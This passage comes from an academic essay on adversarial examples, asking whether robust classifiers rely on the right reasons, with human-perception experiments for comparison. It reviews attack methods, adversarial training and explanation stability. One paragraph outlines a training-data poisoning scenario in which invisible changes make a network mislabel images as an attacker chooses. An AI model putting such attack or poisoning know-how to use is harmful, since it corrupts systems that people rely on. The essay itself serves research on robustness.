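When he used the standard attack, more photographs received the next-class label than the correct one, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. When he instead limited the overall size of the change, with a budget of 2.5, the correct labels were only slightly ahead, at 33.2% to 27.3%. His budgets and networks differed from theirs, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a network's preference for non-robust patterns depends on details of the experiment.

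Nakkiran also describes a task with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. The images are all black or all white, with a little random variation in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a classifier that used overall brightness could resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

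The network learned the correct boundary early in training and then distorted it to fit the wrong labels. Fragility can therefore come from memorising errors in the data, even after a network has found the right feature.

The original team replied that repairing flaws in networks will not remove fragility as long as the data contain useful features that an attacker can reverse. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from such features. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of why attacks designed for one network often fool others. In their own tests, the network designs that learned best from the next-class labels were also most often fooled by attacks on the original network. Nakkiran's attacks fit this trend, since they do not fool other networks and new networks do not learn from them.

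Either explanation could therefore be true of the panda. Testing the altered picture on other networks would provide some evidence. If most of them also classified it as a gibbon, the attack would probably have reversed a pattern that they had all learned.

### A loose definition

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found that the definition of these features covers two quite different kinds. The first, an ensemble, combines many weak and fragile features that together predict the label well, like those in Tsipras's model. The second, which Goh calls a containment, mixes a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one.

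For example, a feature might add together the readings of a hospital's marker and a very unstable detail unrelated to Covid. The sum predicts the label because of the marker, and an attacker can reverse that prediction by changing the detail. The sum therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although neither part is both useful and fragile. Nakkiran's stronger objection is that every data set has non-robust features by this definition, so finding them reveals nothing about the data.

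Ilyas and colleagues admit that the definition is too broad but say that their next-class experiment rules out containments. An attack on the combined feature would reverse only the useless part and leave the marker unchanged. A new network would then learn to associate the marker with the wrong label and do badly on ordinary images. Their networks did fairly well, so the attacks must have changed something useful in itself. The experiment therefore supports a narrower and more interesting claim than the one in the definition.

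### Different ways of learning

Li and colleagues accept that these patterns help a network learn from labelled images, but doubt that this makes them real features. A meaningless mark in the corner of every image of one class would help in the same way. They propose that a real feature should be useful under several ways of learning, and they test three that do not use labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to different versions of one image.
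- Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to restore images after someone has added noise to them.

They made filtered images as in the first experiment, using either an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one as the filter. They trained networks on each set by all four methods, then added a linear classifier to measure how well the networks' internal representations predicted the labels. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the images with robust features scored at least 0.791 under every method, while those with non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the non-robust images scored 0.645 when the network learned from labels but 0.141 with a diffusion model.

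Similarly, attacks made for one label-trained network usually fooled others with different designs, but rarely fooled networks that had learned in a different way, even those with the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features resemble shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

This shows that the patterns are less general than robust features, but it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that they predict labels in new photographs. A pattern can help distinguish cats from dogs without helping to fill in a missing part of a picture. The way the images were made may also have put the methods that learn without labels at a disadvantage. An image filtered by an ordinary network tends to look like the random photograph it started from, not the one that gave it its label. A method that learns without labels will probably learn mostly about what is visible, which here has nothing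 to do with the label. The robust images avoid this problem because they look like their labels.

### Grue emeralds and artefacts

Even if some of these patterns predict labels reliably, people might object that a classifier should recognise an animal by its shape, not by a faint texture that nobody can see. Buckner relates this objection to an older puzzle about which patterns we are entitled to extend from past cases to new ones.

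Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some time t or blue after it. If t is in the future, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two imply different colours for emeralds after t. Mentioning a time in its definition doesn't disqualify "grue", because someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have long used it in their generalisations.

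W. V. Quine argued that the groupings that seem natural to people are probably fairly good guides to what will happen next, because evolution shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this is only a practical defence of relying on those groupings. It doesn't show that other groupings would fail, and Quine expected mature sciences to abandon intuitive similarity in favour of whatever their best theories needed.

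A visible shape and an invisible pattern are rather like "green" and "grue". They usually agree in ordinary photographs, but an attack creates cases in which they disagree. Buckner argues that a pattern shouldn't be dismissed just because people can't see it. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to most people. Buckner also speculates that scientists may need such patterns to predict how proteins fold.

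He says there is often no fact about what an altered image "really" shows. That may be true of images generated from nothing, but it seems wrong about the panda. The camera was pointing at a panda, and small changes to the file don't alter that, so the shape rather than the pattern gives the right answer here.

Buckner doesn't think people should trust every predictive pattern. Besides real signals and random noise, he describes artefacts, which are products of how a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph contains information about where the light was, but its appearance depends as much on the lens. When Buckner was in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route regularly gave him a migraine aura. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

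Buckner suggests three ways of identifying artefacts in neural networks. Researchers can find out which design choices produce them, as they did for the checkerboard patterns that once spoiled computer-generated images. They can check whether a feature appears under several independent methods. They can also change the feature and look for other effects, which a real feature should produce and an artefact should not, just as curing a migraine that distorts someone's view of a forest would not change the forest.

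The experiments give a mixed result on the second test. The same patterns influence networks with different designs, which suggests that they aren't artefacts of any one design. But they don't carry over well to other ways of learning, so they might be artefacts of learning from labels. Buckner warns that this test is hard to interpret until researchers know which choices produce which features. The possible bias in Li and colleagues' images is an example of this difficulty.

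### Are invisible patterns wrong reasons?

The experiments do not settle whether these features are right reasons in the causal sense. A photograph is correctly labeled "cat" because there was a cat in front of the camera. A faint pattern that predicts "cat" might come from the fine texture of fur or from the indoor lighting in which people tend to photograph cats. Fur texture would be a right reason and lighting a shortcut, but both could predict labels in new photographs from the same source, so the next-class experiment can't distinguish them. Researchers would have to vary the animal and the lighting separately.

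Calling a pattern an artefact doesn't settle whether a classifier that uses it is right for the right reason. A classifier that uses lens flares to detect a bright light is responding to an effect of that light, even though the lens has shaped the effect. Nakkiran's attacks don't reveal the reason for the original label, since their changes don't correspond to any pattern that helped produce it.

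In the human sense of "right reason", a pattern that people cannot see is a wrong reason by definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept a version of this, calling adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". They say that as long as networks use such patterns, no explanation of their outputs can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. That is a serious drawback for a doctor who wants to check a diagnosis, but it doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be correct.

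Non-robust patterns automatically fail in the counterfactual sense if every image within the perturbation budget counts as a similar case. They do better if only new photographs count. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that differs somewhat from the original. The network trained on next-class labels was right 44% of the time, about the same as before, while the one trained on random labels fell from 63.3% to 55%.

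Neither result shows that the patterns would survive a change of camera or image-processing software, and the link between the patterns and the labels can be broken without anyone noticing. Nakkiran points out that the next-class experiment also works in reverse. Suppose an attacker made invisible changes to every training photograph but left all the labels correct. Judging by the original figures, a network trained on those photographs would mislabel 43.7% of ordinary photographs as the attacker chose, calling cats "birds" and dogs "deer".

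## Experiments on whether robustness and right reasons go together

Removing non-robust features from the training photographs makes a network harder to attack, but the features that remain may still be shortcuts. A pattern that survives every small change to a photograph of a deer could be the deer's antlers or the forest behind it. If "right reason" has its causal sense, there are four possible cases:

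| | Right reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Recognises a deer by its antlers | Recognises a deer by the forest behind it |
| Fragile | Adds up 1,000 faint traces of lung disease | Adds up 1,000 faint traces of one hospital's scanner |

Robustness is sufficient for right reasons only if no robust classifier relies on wrong reasons, and necessary only if every classifier that relies on right reasons is robust. If exceptions to both are possible but rare, robustness is still useful evidence. Invented examples can't show how rare the exceptions are, so researchers have to train networks and find out what those networks use to classify inputs.

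### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network to lower its average loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. Adversarial training uses the highest loss that an attacker could cause on each image instead:

minimise over f: E[ max L(y, f(x + η)) ]

Here L is the loss, and the maximum covers every change η within the budget. This is a min-max problem because the trainer minimizes the largest loss the attacker can cause. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so the software approximates it with a series of small steps that each raise the loss. Whenever a step leaves the budget, the software goes back to the nearest image inside it. This method, called projected gradient descent, is usually a stronger attack than the single step that Goodfellow and colleagues used. The software then adjusts the network to lower the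 loss on the altered images and repeats the process with new ones.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without adversarial training. The ordinary network labelled 96.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0.0% against changes with an overall size of up to 0.5. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 90.8% and raised robust accuracy to 70.4%.

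A feature helps if it lowers the worst-case loss, whether it belongs to the animal or to the scenery, because the formula has no term for the classifier's reasons.

### Changes that people can recognise

Augustin and colleagues made visual counterfactuals to look for the features that their networks respond to. A visual counterfactual is the image within a set distance of the original that makes the network most confident in a chosen class. It shows, for example, how a picture would have to change for the network to call it a cat.

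Making such an image is the same as attacking the network, usually with a larger budget than in training. The budgets went up to 3, which allows an average change of about 0.05 to each number in a CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network quickly became very confident in the chosen class, but the change looked like fine noise. Attacks on the adversarially trained network often produced recognisable features of the chosen class, such as pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer.

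These pictures are good evidence that adversarial training helps with right reasons in the human sense, meaning features that people can recognise. They also fit Goodfellow and colleagues' impression from the weights of their digit network. But they show only what is enough to raise the network's confidence. A network that responds to antlers may also respond to trees, which people recognise just as easily, so a recognisable feature can still be a shortcut.

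Augustin and colleagues found that the same networks could also be confident about images that belonged to none of the ten classes. Equal confidence in every class would be 10% each. The ordinary network's highest confidence on these images averaged 62.0%, and the adversarially trained network's was only a little lower, at 55.8%.

To fix this, they added a second min-max problem. They altered unrelated images to make the network as confident as possible, then trained it to remain undecided on them. With a training budget of 0.25 for the CIFAR-10 photographs, the network had an ordinary accuracy of 93.5%, a robust accuracy of 70.5% at a budget of 0.5, and an average highest confidence of 33.9% on unrelated images. An adversarially trained network without the second problem can thus be nearly as robust on pictures of animals and vehicles, but much more confident that unrelated images show them.

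### Robust networks and backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested directly whether robust networks use the object or its surroundings. They compared 20 adversarially trained networks of two sizes with ordinary networks of the same sizes. The adversarially trained networks learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each size, five were trained against attacks that limit the total change to an image, and five against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The five networks in each group were trained with different limits.

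One test pastes objects onto backgrounds taken either from another picture of the same class or from a random picture. A network that ignores backgrounds should do equally well on both. The larger ordinary network lost 9.7% of its accuracy when random backgrounds replaced same-class ones, while a network of the same size trained with an overall budget of 5 lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks trained with an overall budget had a larger gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten trained with a per-pixel budget did.

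In a second test, networks have to tell land birds from water birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer for each network on these pictures. When the background didn't match, all ten networks adversarially trained with an overall budget lost more accuracy than the comparable ordinary network, as did six of the ten trained with a per-pixel budget. The case against robust networks is therefore strong for training with an overall budget. For training with a per-pixel budget, the results of five and six out of ten in the two tests are close to what tossing a coin would give.

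The networks also did worse on photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, even after accounting for their lower ordinary accuracy. They showed no such extra drop on pictures with noise or blur, which affect the object and the background alike. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the drop to the unfamiliar backgrounds, but the household photographs also show objects from odd angles, so they are weaker evidence than the pasted pictures.

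A small example explains why an attacker's budget can push a network towards a shortcut. Suppose a model must predict a number y from two features, a real sign and a background, and both equal y in the training data. It predicts

a × sign + b × background, with a + b = 1

Every such model is perfectly accurate when nobody attacks. An attacker with a total budget of ε can move the prediction by ε√(a² + b²). That is ε if the model uses only the real sign (a = 1, b = 0), but about 0.71ε if it uses the sign and the background equally, because the attacker then has to split the budget between them.

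An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can move the prediction by up to ε(|a| + |b|), which is ε in both cases. The background gives no advantage here unless it varies more than the real sign. For example, if the background equals 3y, a model can use it alone with a weight of 1/3, and the attacker can move the prediction by only ε/3.

Moayeri and colleagues prove a more general result for linear models whose inputs and errors follow bell curves:

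worst-case loss = (1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π)σ + ε‖w‖)²

The ordinary average squared error is σ², and ‖w‖ is the size of the weights, which is √(a² + b²) for an overall budget and |a| + |b| for a per-feature budget. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to σ². As ε grows, a model can do better with smaller weights even if they increase its ordinary error, and it can shrink them by spreading its reliance onto shortcuts. The result assumes that the real signs and the shortcuts are separate inputs, but in a photograph they may overlap.

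In their last experiment, Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 networks a new shortcut by tinting most images in five classes slightly red and most images in the other five slightly green. The more reliable the tint was, the better the networks did under attack on test images with the same tints. This improvement was up to four times as large as the improvement on unattacked images. The researchers acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that giving a real network a wrong reason for its answers can make it more robust.

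### When the true label changes

A robust classifier must ignore small changes, even though some of them matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an image whose true class has changed although the network's response has not. Its experiments altered the visible content of almost any image without changing the network's activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) then reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to such images than undefended classifiers.

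*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing only 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but classifiers that are too robust still label it a 3.

Their automated method starts with a digit and searches the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then changes the original towards that image as far as the budget allows. The method does not use the classifier under test. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

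The table gives the success rate of each attack on 100 digits. The last two columns cover only the digits that people relabelled, and show how often each network assigned the same new label. The adversarially trained network was trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

| Change allowed | People agreed on a new label | Undefended network agreed with people | Adversarially trained network agreed with people |
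|---|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Only the middle row stays within the budget that the second network was trained to resist. In that row, the network's label never changed to match what people saw. Few digits were relabelled, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern with several other defences. By the counterfactual standard, the undefended network had the better reasons here, since its label changed more often when the right answer did.

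A mathematical proof shows that, for 87% of the test digits, one classifier will keep the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automated examples at that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people just 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label will stay the same, and for these images the label should have changed.

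With a budget of 0.3, people agreed on a new label for about a fifth of the altered digits. This also casts doubt on the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, which seem to make any budget below about 0.368 safe for digits. They measured those distances on a data set of tidy, centred digits that leaves out many of the ambiguous shapes between them.

Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network can be this robust without following the shape of the digit. Counting the bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this data set, and a change of 0.4 per pixel doesn't destroy this clue. But a thickly drawn 3 could have as many bright pixels as a thin 8. Tramèr and colleagues call such clues overly robust features.

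They also describe a task in which the true feature is either +0.5 or −0.5, and a shortcut, either +1 or −1, matches the true label 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.99 can reverse the sign of the true feature but not of the shortcut. A classifier that uses only the shortcut therefore has a robust accuracy of 99%, while one that uses only the true feature has a robust accuracy of zero. The wrong classifier scores higher because the original label still counts as correct after the attacker has reversed the feature that determines it.

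Even digit networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these images than undefended ones. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but it would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because anyone who had it could give each new image the label of its nearest labelled example.

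The evidence for photographs is thinner. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought that networks for photographs were not yet robust enough to make the problem obvious. They cite work in which a chosen change of 16/255 per pixel made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Augustin and colleagues also questioned whether anyone should demand robustness to changes larger than 1.0 overall, because features of the new class were visible in their CIFAR-10 and house-number images when the overall change was limited to that size.

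Tramèr and colleagues mention earlier findings that the internal layers of ordinary networks often describe pairs of images in nearly the same way even though people would classify them differently, and that such pairs are hard to find for robust networks. As a network becomes more robust, its internal description may therefore move closer to what people see while its final label responds less to small changes that matter.

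### A book review that attacks could not flip

The top right case also seems to occur with text. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2025) examines a classifier that labels Amazon reviews positive or negative. The classifier correctly and confidently labelled one review negative because of words that seemed unrelated to its complaint that a book was too slow. The words that seemed to influence its prediction most included "back", "the", "anything" and "through".

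The researchers identified these words with LIME, a method that approximates a classifier near one input with a simple linear model, which gives each word a weight. They then attacked the review with TextAttack, a collection of automated attacks on text, and also replaced words with synonyms by hand. The label stayed negative every time. They conclude that a prediction can withstand such attacks and still be untrustworthy, by which they mean based on words unrelated to the label.

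But removing some of the irrelevant words changed the label to positive, although the complaints remained. The label was robust only under a threat model that allowed substitutions and excluded these deletions. Adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review made its label negative.

It is also unclear how much the irrelevant words mattered. The synonym attack replaced "back" with "end" and "through" with "by", and the label did not change. If the classifier depended on those words, replacing them should have affected its answer. Perhaps it depended on common function words in general, or on a combination of words that a list of separate weights can't describe. It is hard to tell from only one review.

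The study's broader results suggest that relying on wrong reasons does make a classifier easier to attack. Nguyen Tung and colleagues built a program that checks whether the words a classifier gives the most weight are related in meaning to the predicted class. They then used the unrelated words it flagged to guide a new attack, which was more effective than an existing method called A2T and needed fewer changes.

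### Does training for better reasons bring robustness?

Researchers can also try to improve a network's reasons and see whether it becomes harder to attack. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) did this with a mathematical theory of what it means for a neuron to be a reason for a label.

Suppose someone is about to see one image from a set and thinks every image equally likely. To measure how strongly a neuron counts as a reason for "this is a 3", multiply the probability of each image by e raised to the neuron's activation on that image, then compare the odds of a 3 before and after:

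strength = ½ log(new odds ÷ old odds)

If the neuron's activation is 2 on every image of a 3 and −2 on images of all other digits, the odds rise by a factor of e⁴ and the strength is 2. A neuron with the same activation on every image has a strength of zero.

Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a small digit network to lower its usual loss and also to make each of its ten output neurons a stronger reason for its own digit. A second network started with the same weights and saw the same training images, but had only the usual loss. Their accuracies on ordinary digits were almost identical, at 99.12% and 99.11%. Under the fast gradient sign method, the network trained for reasons did better:

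| Budget per pixel | Trained for reasons | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.25 | 44.6% | 27.1% |

This is a real gain from training that included no attacks. But it was measured with a single, fairly weak attack, so the true robust accuracies may be much lower. The gain is also modest compared with that from adversarial training. A different digit network, adversarially trained by Goodfellow and colleagues, classified 82.1% of digits correctly under the same attack with a budget of 0.25.

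A variation on the experiment makes the link between robustness and right reasons look weaker. Hornischer and Leitgeb tried another way of rewarding good reasons, which improved the network more by their own tests but left it no more robust than the ordinary one. In one of these tests, they altered the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for a chosen digit and checked whether the network then answered with that digit. For nine of the ten digits, it did so in well over 90% of cases, compared with around 60% without the training.

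A more basic reason for caution is that the theory measures how closely a neuron's activation follows the label, but not what in the image causes it. If every 3 in the data had a white mark in one corner, a neuron that detected only the mark could have the same strength of 2. The training can therefore strengthen a shortcut as easily as a right reason in the causal sense.

Augustin and colleagues also tested an earlier method that comes closer to training against wrong reasons. It trains normally on labelled photographs, but also attacks unrelated images and trains the network to have low confidence on them, to discourage confidence based on irrelevant patterns. Although the training never attacked the labelled photographs, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 52.3% at a budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy rose from 0.9% to 28.8% on house numbers, and from 0.0% to only 6.2% on Restricted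 ImageNet with a budget of 3.5.

These results suggest that discouraging some wrong reasons can make a network more robust, but how much depends heavily on the data. They also don't cleanly separate the effect of discouraging wrong reasons from the effect of teaching the network to give steady outputs when pixels change slightly. Attacking the unrelated images does both, and the steadiness might carry over to the labelled photographs whatever features the network uses.

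Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, checked a classifier's reasons after training, without changing the training itself. They added a layer that learns to detect concepts such as "whatever cats and dogs share that other classes lack". An answer of "cat" passes the check only if the layer detects the concepts that belong to cats and no others.

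On CIFAR-10, 91% of answers passed the check, and 93% of those were correct, compared with 48% of the answers that failed. The check also caught at least 98% of altered images from three common attacks, but only 41% from a fourth. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it caught about half of the altered images or slightly fewer. An attacker who knew about the check could try to change the concepts along with the label, but in the CIFAR-10 examples the changes needed were large enough for people to see.

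So an answer that fits the network's other outputs is more likely to be correct and harder to fake, but the network may still have the wrong reason for it. Nobody specifies the concepts, and people might not recognise them. Cats and dogs in the photographs might share fur, or they might share a living-room carpet. If a network used the carpet for both the label and the concept, its outputs would still fit together.

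### Explanations that change too easily

Small changes to an input can alter a classifier's label as well as the explanation most people would use to check its reasons, such as a saliency map or a list of important words.

Many saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Suppose a classifier has one input x and the output

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x)

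The second term never changes the output by more than 0.001, so the output is approximately x. But the gradient is 1 + 10 cos(10,000x). At x = 0 it is 11, which suggests that raising x strongly raises the output. At x = 0.000314, where the output is almost the same, the gradient is about −9, so the explanation reverses.

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) describes similar problems with explanation methods in use. Adding a constant to the input data led several kinds of saliency map to highlight the wrong features, even though the network's prediction did not change. In other work, saliency maps for trained networks looked strikingly similar to those for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In some studies, two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, rarely agreed.

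Schuster and Boge propose two criteria for trusting an explanation. The first, explanation method robustness, applies to a single method. Let z₁ and z₂ each stand for an input together with the classifier's output, and let A(z) be the explanation that method A gives. Then:

if z₁ and z₂ are close, A(z₁) and A(z₂) must be close

if z₁ and z₂ are far apart, A(z₁) and A(z₂) must be far apart

The user chooses how to measure distance and what counts as close. The second rule can allow occasional exceptions, because two different images may correctly have the same explanation. A version of this rule compares whole networks, and maps that look the same for trained and random networks violate it.

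Their other criterion, explanatory robustness, compares methods meant to explain the same thing. For the same input and output, two methods should give nearly the same explanation, and their explanations should differ when the inputs and outputs differ substantially. Agreement between methods means little until each has passed the first criterion, because two methods that highlight the outline of every object would agree about any network.

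Including the output in z matters for adversarial examples. GoogLeNet labels the two panda pictures differently, so a good explanation should differ too. A method that gave the same map for both would hide the classifier's weakness. If the map changes while the label and the picture stay nearly the same, the first rule counts against the method.

That verdict can be unfair, as the sine example shows. The gradient correctly describes the classifier at each point, and it jumps about because the classifier's output has tiny ripples. The problem is then partly in the classifier, and adversarial training might help. Moayeri and colleagues note earlier findings that the gradients of adversarially trained networks correspond better to what people see, and that researchers have used this to find faults in models. Robustness could therefore make a classifier's reasons easier to inspect even when it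 doesn't improve them.

Schuster and Boge treat their criteria as necessary but not sufficient, and accept that consistent explanations can be wrong. They offer no new experiments, and nobody yet knows how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct. Cresswell (2025) adds in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that an explanation may fail to reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex or race. Stability would then only make the misleading explanation more convincing.

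## Experiments on people: does human judgement meet the standard?

Vandenburgh replied to those who demand robustness that people are not robust either, and we trust them anyway. But his examples were liars, painted mules and fake barns, which involve large changes to the world. His reply would be stronger if people were also fooled by changes as small as the one that made GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

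Saying that an attack "fools people" can mean very different things. The attack may make people slightly more likely to pick one answer when forced to choose, lead them to confidently mislabel a picture that still shows what it showed before, or change the picture so much that the new label is correct. Only confident mislabelling matches what happened to GoogLeNet.

### A fifteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Nobody can compute an attack directly from a person's brain, so the researchers designed each change to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value changed by up to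 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is about 18 times the change to the panda and large enough for people to see.

Any change to a picture can cause mistakes, so the researchers also showed people pictures to which the same changes had been added upside down. These flipped changes hardly affected the networks. Counting each person once for every pair of labels they worked with, 61 of 91 did worse on the attacked pictures than on those with flipped changes. In another test, with slightly larger changes, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's label more than half the time.

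*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and exactly the same numbers of participants, so it is probably a second analysis of the same data, not a replication. The attacked pictures raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped ones.

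Elsayed and colleagues say that their changes would not generally mislead someone with unlimited time. However, they checked one striking example, a spider that people often took for a snake, with an email survey of 13 people. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog test without a time limit. People mislabelled 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the flipped ones. They were usually right, but the gap of 4.6 points is within the range for brief viewing. The researchers accept that some changes may simply have hidden useful parts of the animal, which would be ordinary damage to the picture.

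### The more cat-like omelette

The main experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 on the same scale, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one, 389 people compared two altered versions of the same photograph. With a photograph of an omelette, for example, one version might push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's choices depended on the question, which would not have happened if they had always picked the clearer picture.

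With a change of 2, about the size of the change to the panda, people chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time, and a network that the attack was not designed for chose it 85.3% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the human result is what we would expect if the change decided 4% of the answers and the rest were random. The equivalent figure for the network is about 71%. Some participants were probably not paying attention, which would pull the human result towards 50%, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

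This is a small bias in a forced choice, and a person who picks the more cat-like omelette still thinks it is an omelette. When people labelled single pictures, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16. The experiment is better evidence about non-robust features than about human fragility. Ilyas and colleagues treated these features as ones people cannot use, but human vision seems to respond very weakly to some of them.

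### Guessing what a machine would say

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given an image. They ran eight online experiments, seven with 200 people and one with 400, and left each image on the screen until the person answered. Many of the images were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel". Others were digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, or photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner.

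The original paper mostly reported how many people did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used its data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine on average.

| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, 2 labels | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
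| Altered digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |

With 48 labels to choose from, a person could beat chance by matching the machine on just two of the 48 images. None of the 335 people who did either version of this task matched it on as many as half. Dujmović and colleagues then gave people four labels that all suited the image, such as "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a glowing orange curve. Agreement with the machine fell to 28.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance. People had probably been using colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels.

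Even perfect agreement between people's guesses and a machine's labels would tell us little about the machine's fragility, because a person can work out that the machine read a 4 as a 7 without misreading the 4 themselves. Zhou and Firestone point out that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, whereas a network has to pick the best match from its list of labels. Buckner adds that nobody trained the networks to distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is. These limits fairly excuse a network for labelling a golden blob a bagel, but they don't excuse GoogLeNet's mislabelling of a panda picture, because the picture still looked like a panda and "panda" was on the list.

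Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered picture of a panda. But they think this may have little to do with how people recognise animals, because such changes are often too small for the eye to detect or for a monitor to display. If so, people resist the attack partly because their eyes never register the change, and their resistance is weak evidence that they have better reasons than the network for answering "panda". A network given a photograph of the altered picture would probably resist the attack too.

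### Changing what most people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced a far larger effect by using adversarially trained networks to design the changes. They showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and offered nine labels, including "dog", "bird" and "crab". The overall size of a change was at most 30, an average of about 0.077 for each of the 150,528 numbers in an image. They note on their project page that attack studies typically use changes of up to 3, and that two natural photographs are typically about 130 apart.

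After these changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular label, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

As with the linear classifier, chosen changes can have very different effects from random ones. Researchers had thought changes of this size wouldn't affect people's judgement because random changes of up to 30 don't. The same loss of accuracy still took about twice as large a change for people as for the adversarially trained networks.

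By the usual definition, people's robust accuracy at this budget is at most about 10%. It could be lower, since these attacks were designed for networks rather than people. But the definition counts the original label as correct. If most people now see a bird, "bird" may be the right answer to what the picture shows, though it is still the wrong answer to what was in front of the camera. For example, a doctor who saw disease in an X-ray altered this way would be mistaken, because the patient's lungs have not changed.

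This supports Vandenburgh's claim that a determined adversary can deceive a competent observer. It doesn't show that people share GoogLeNet's weakness, because GoogLeNet changed its answer while the picture still plainly showed a panda.

### Pictures that no longer show their label

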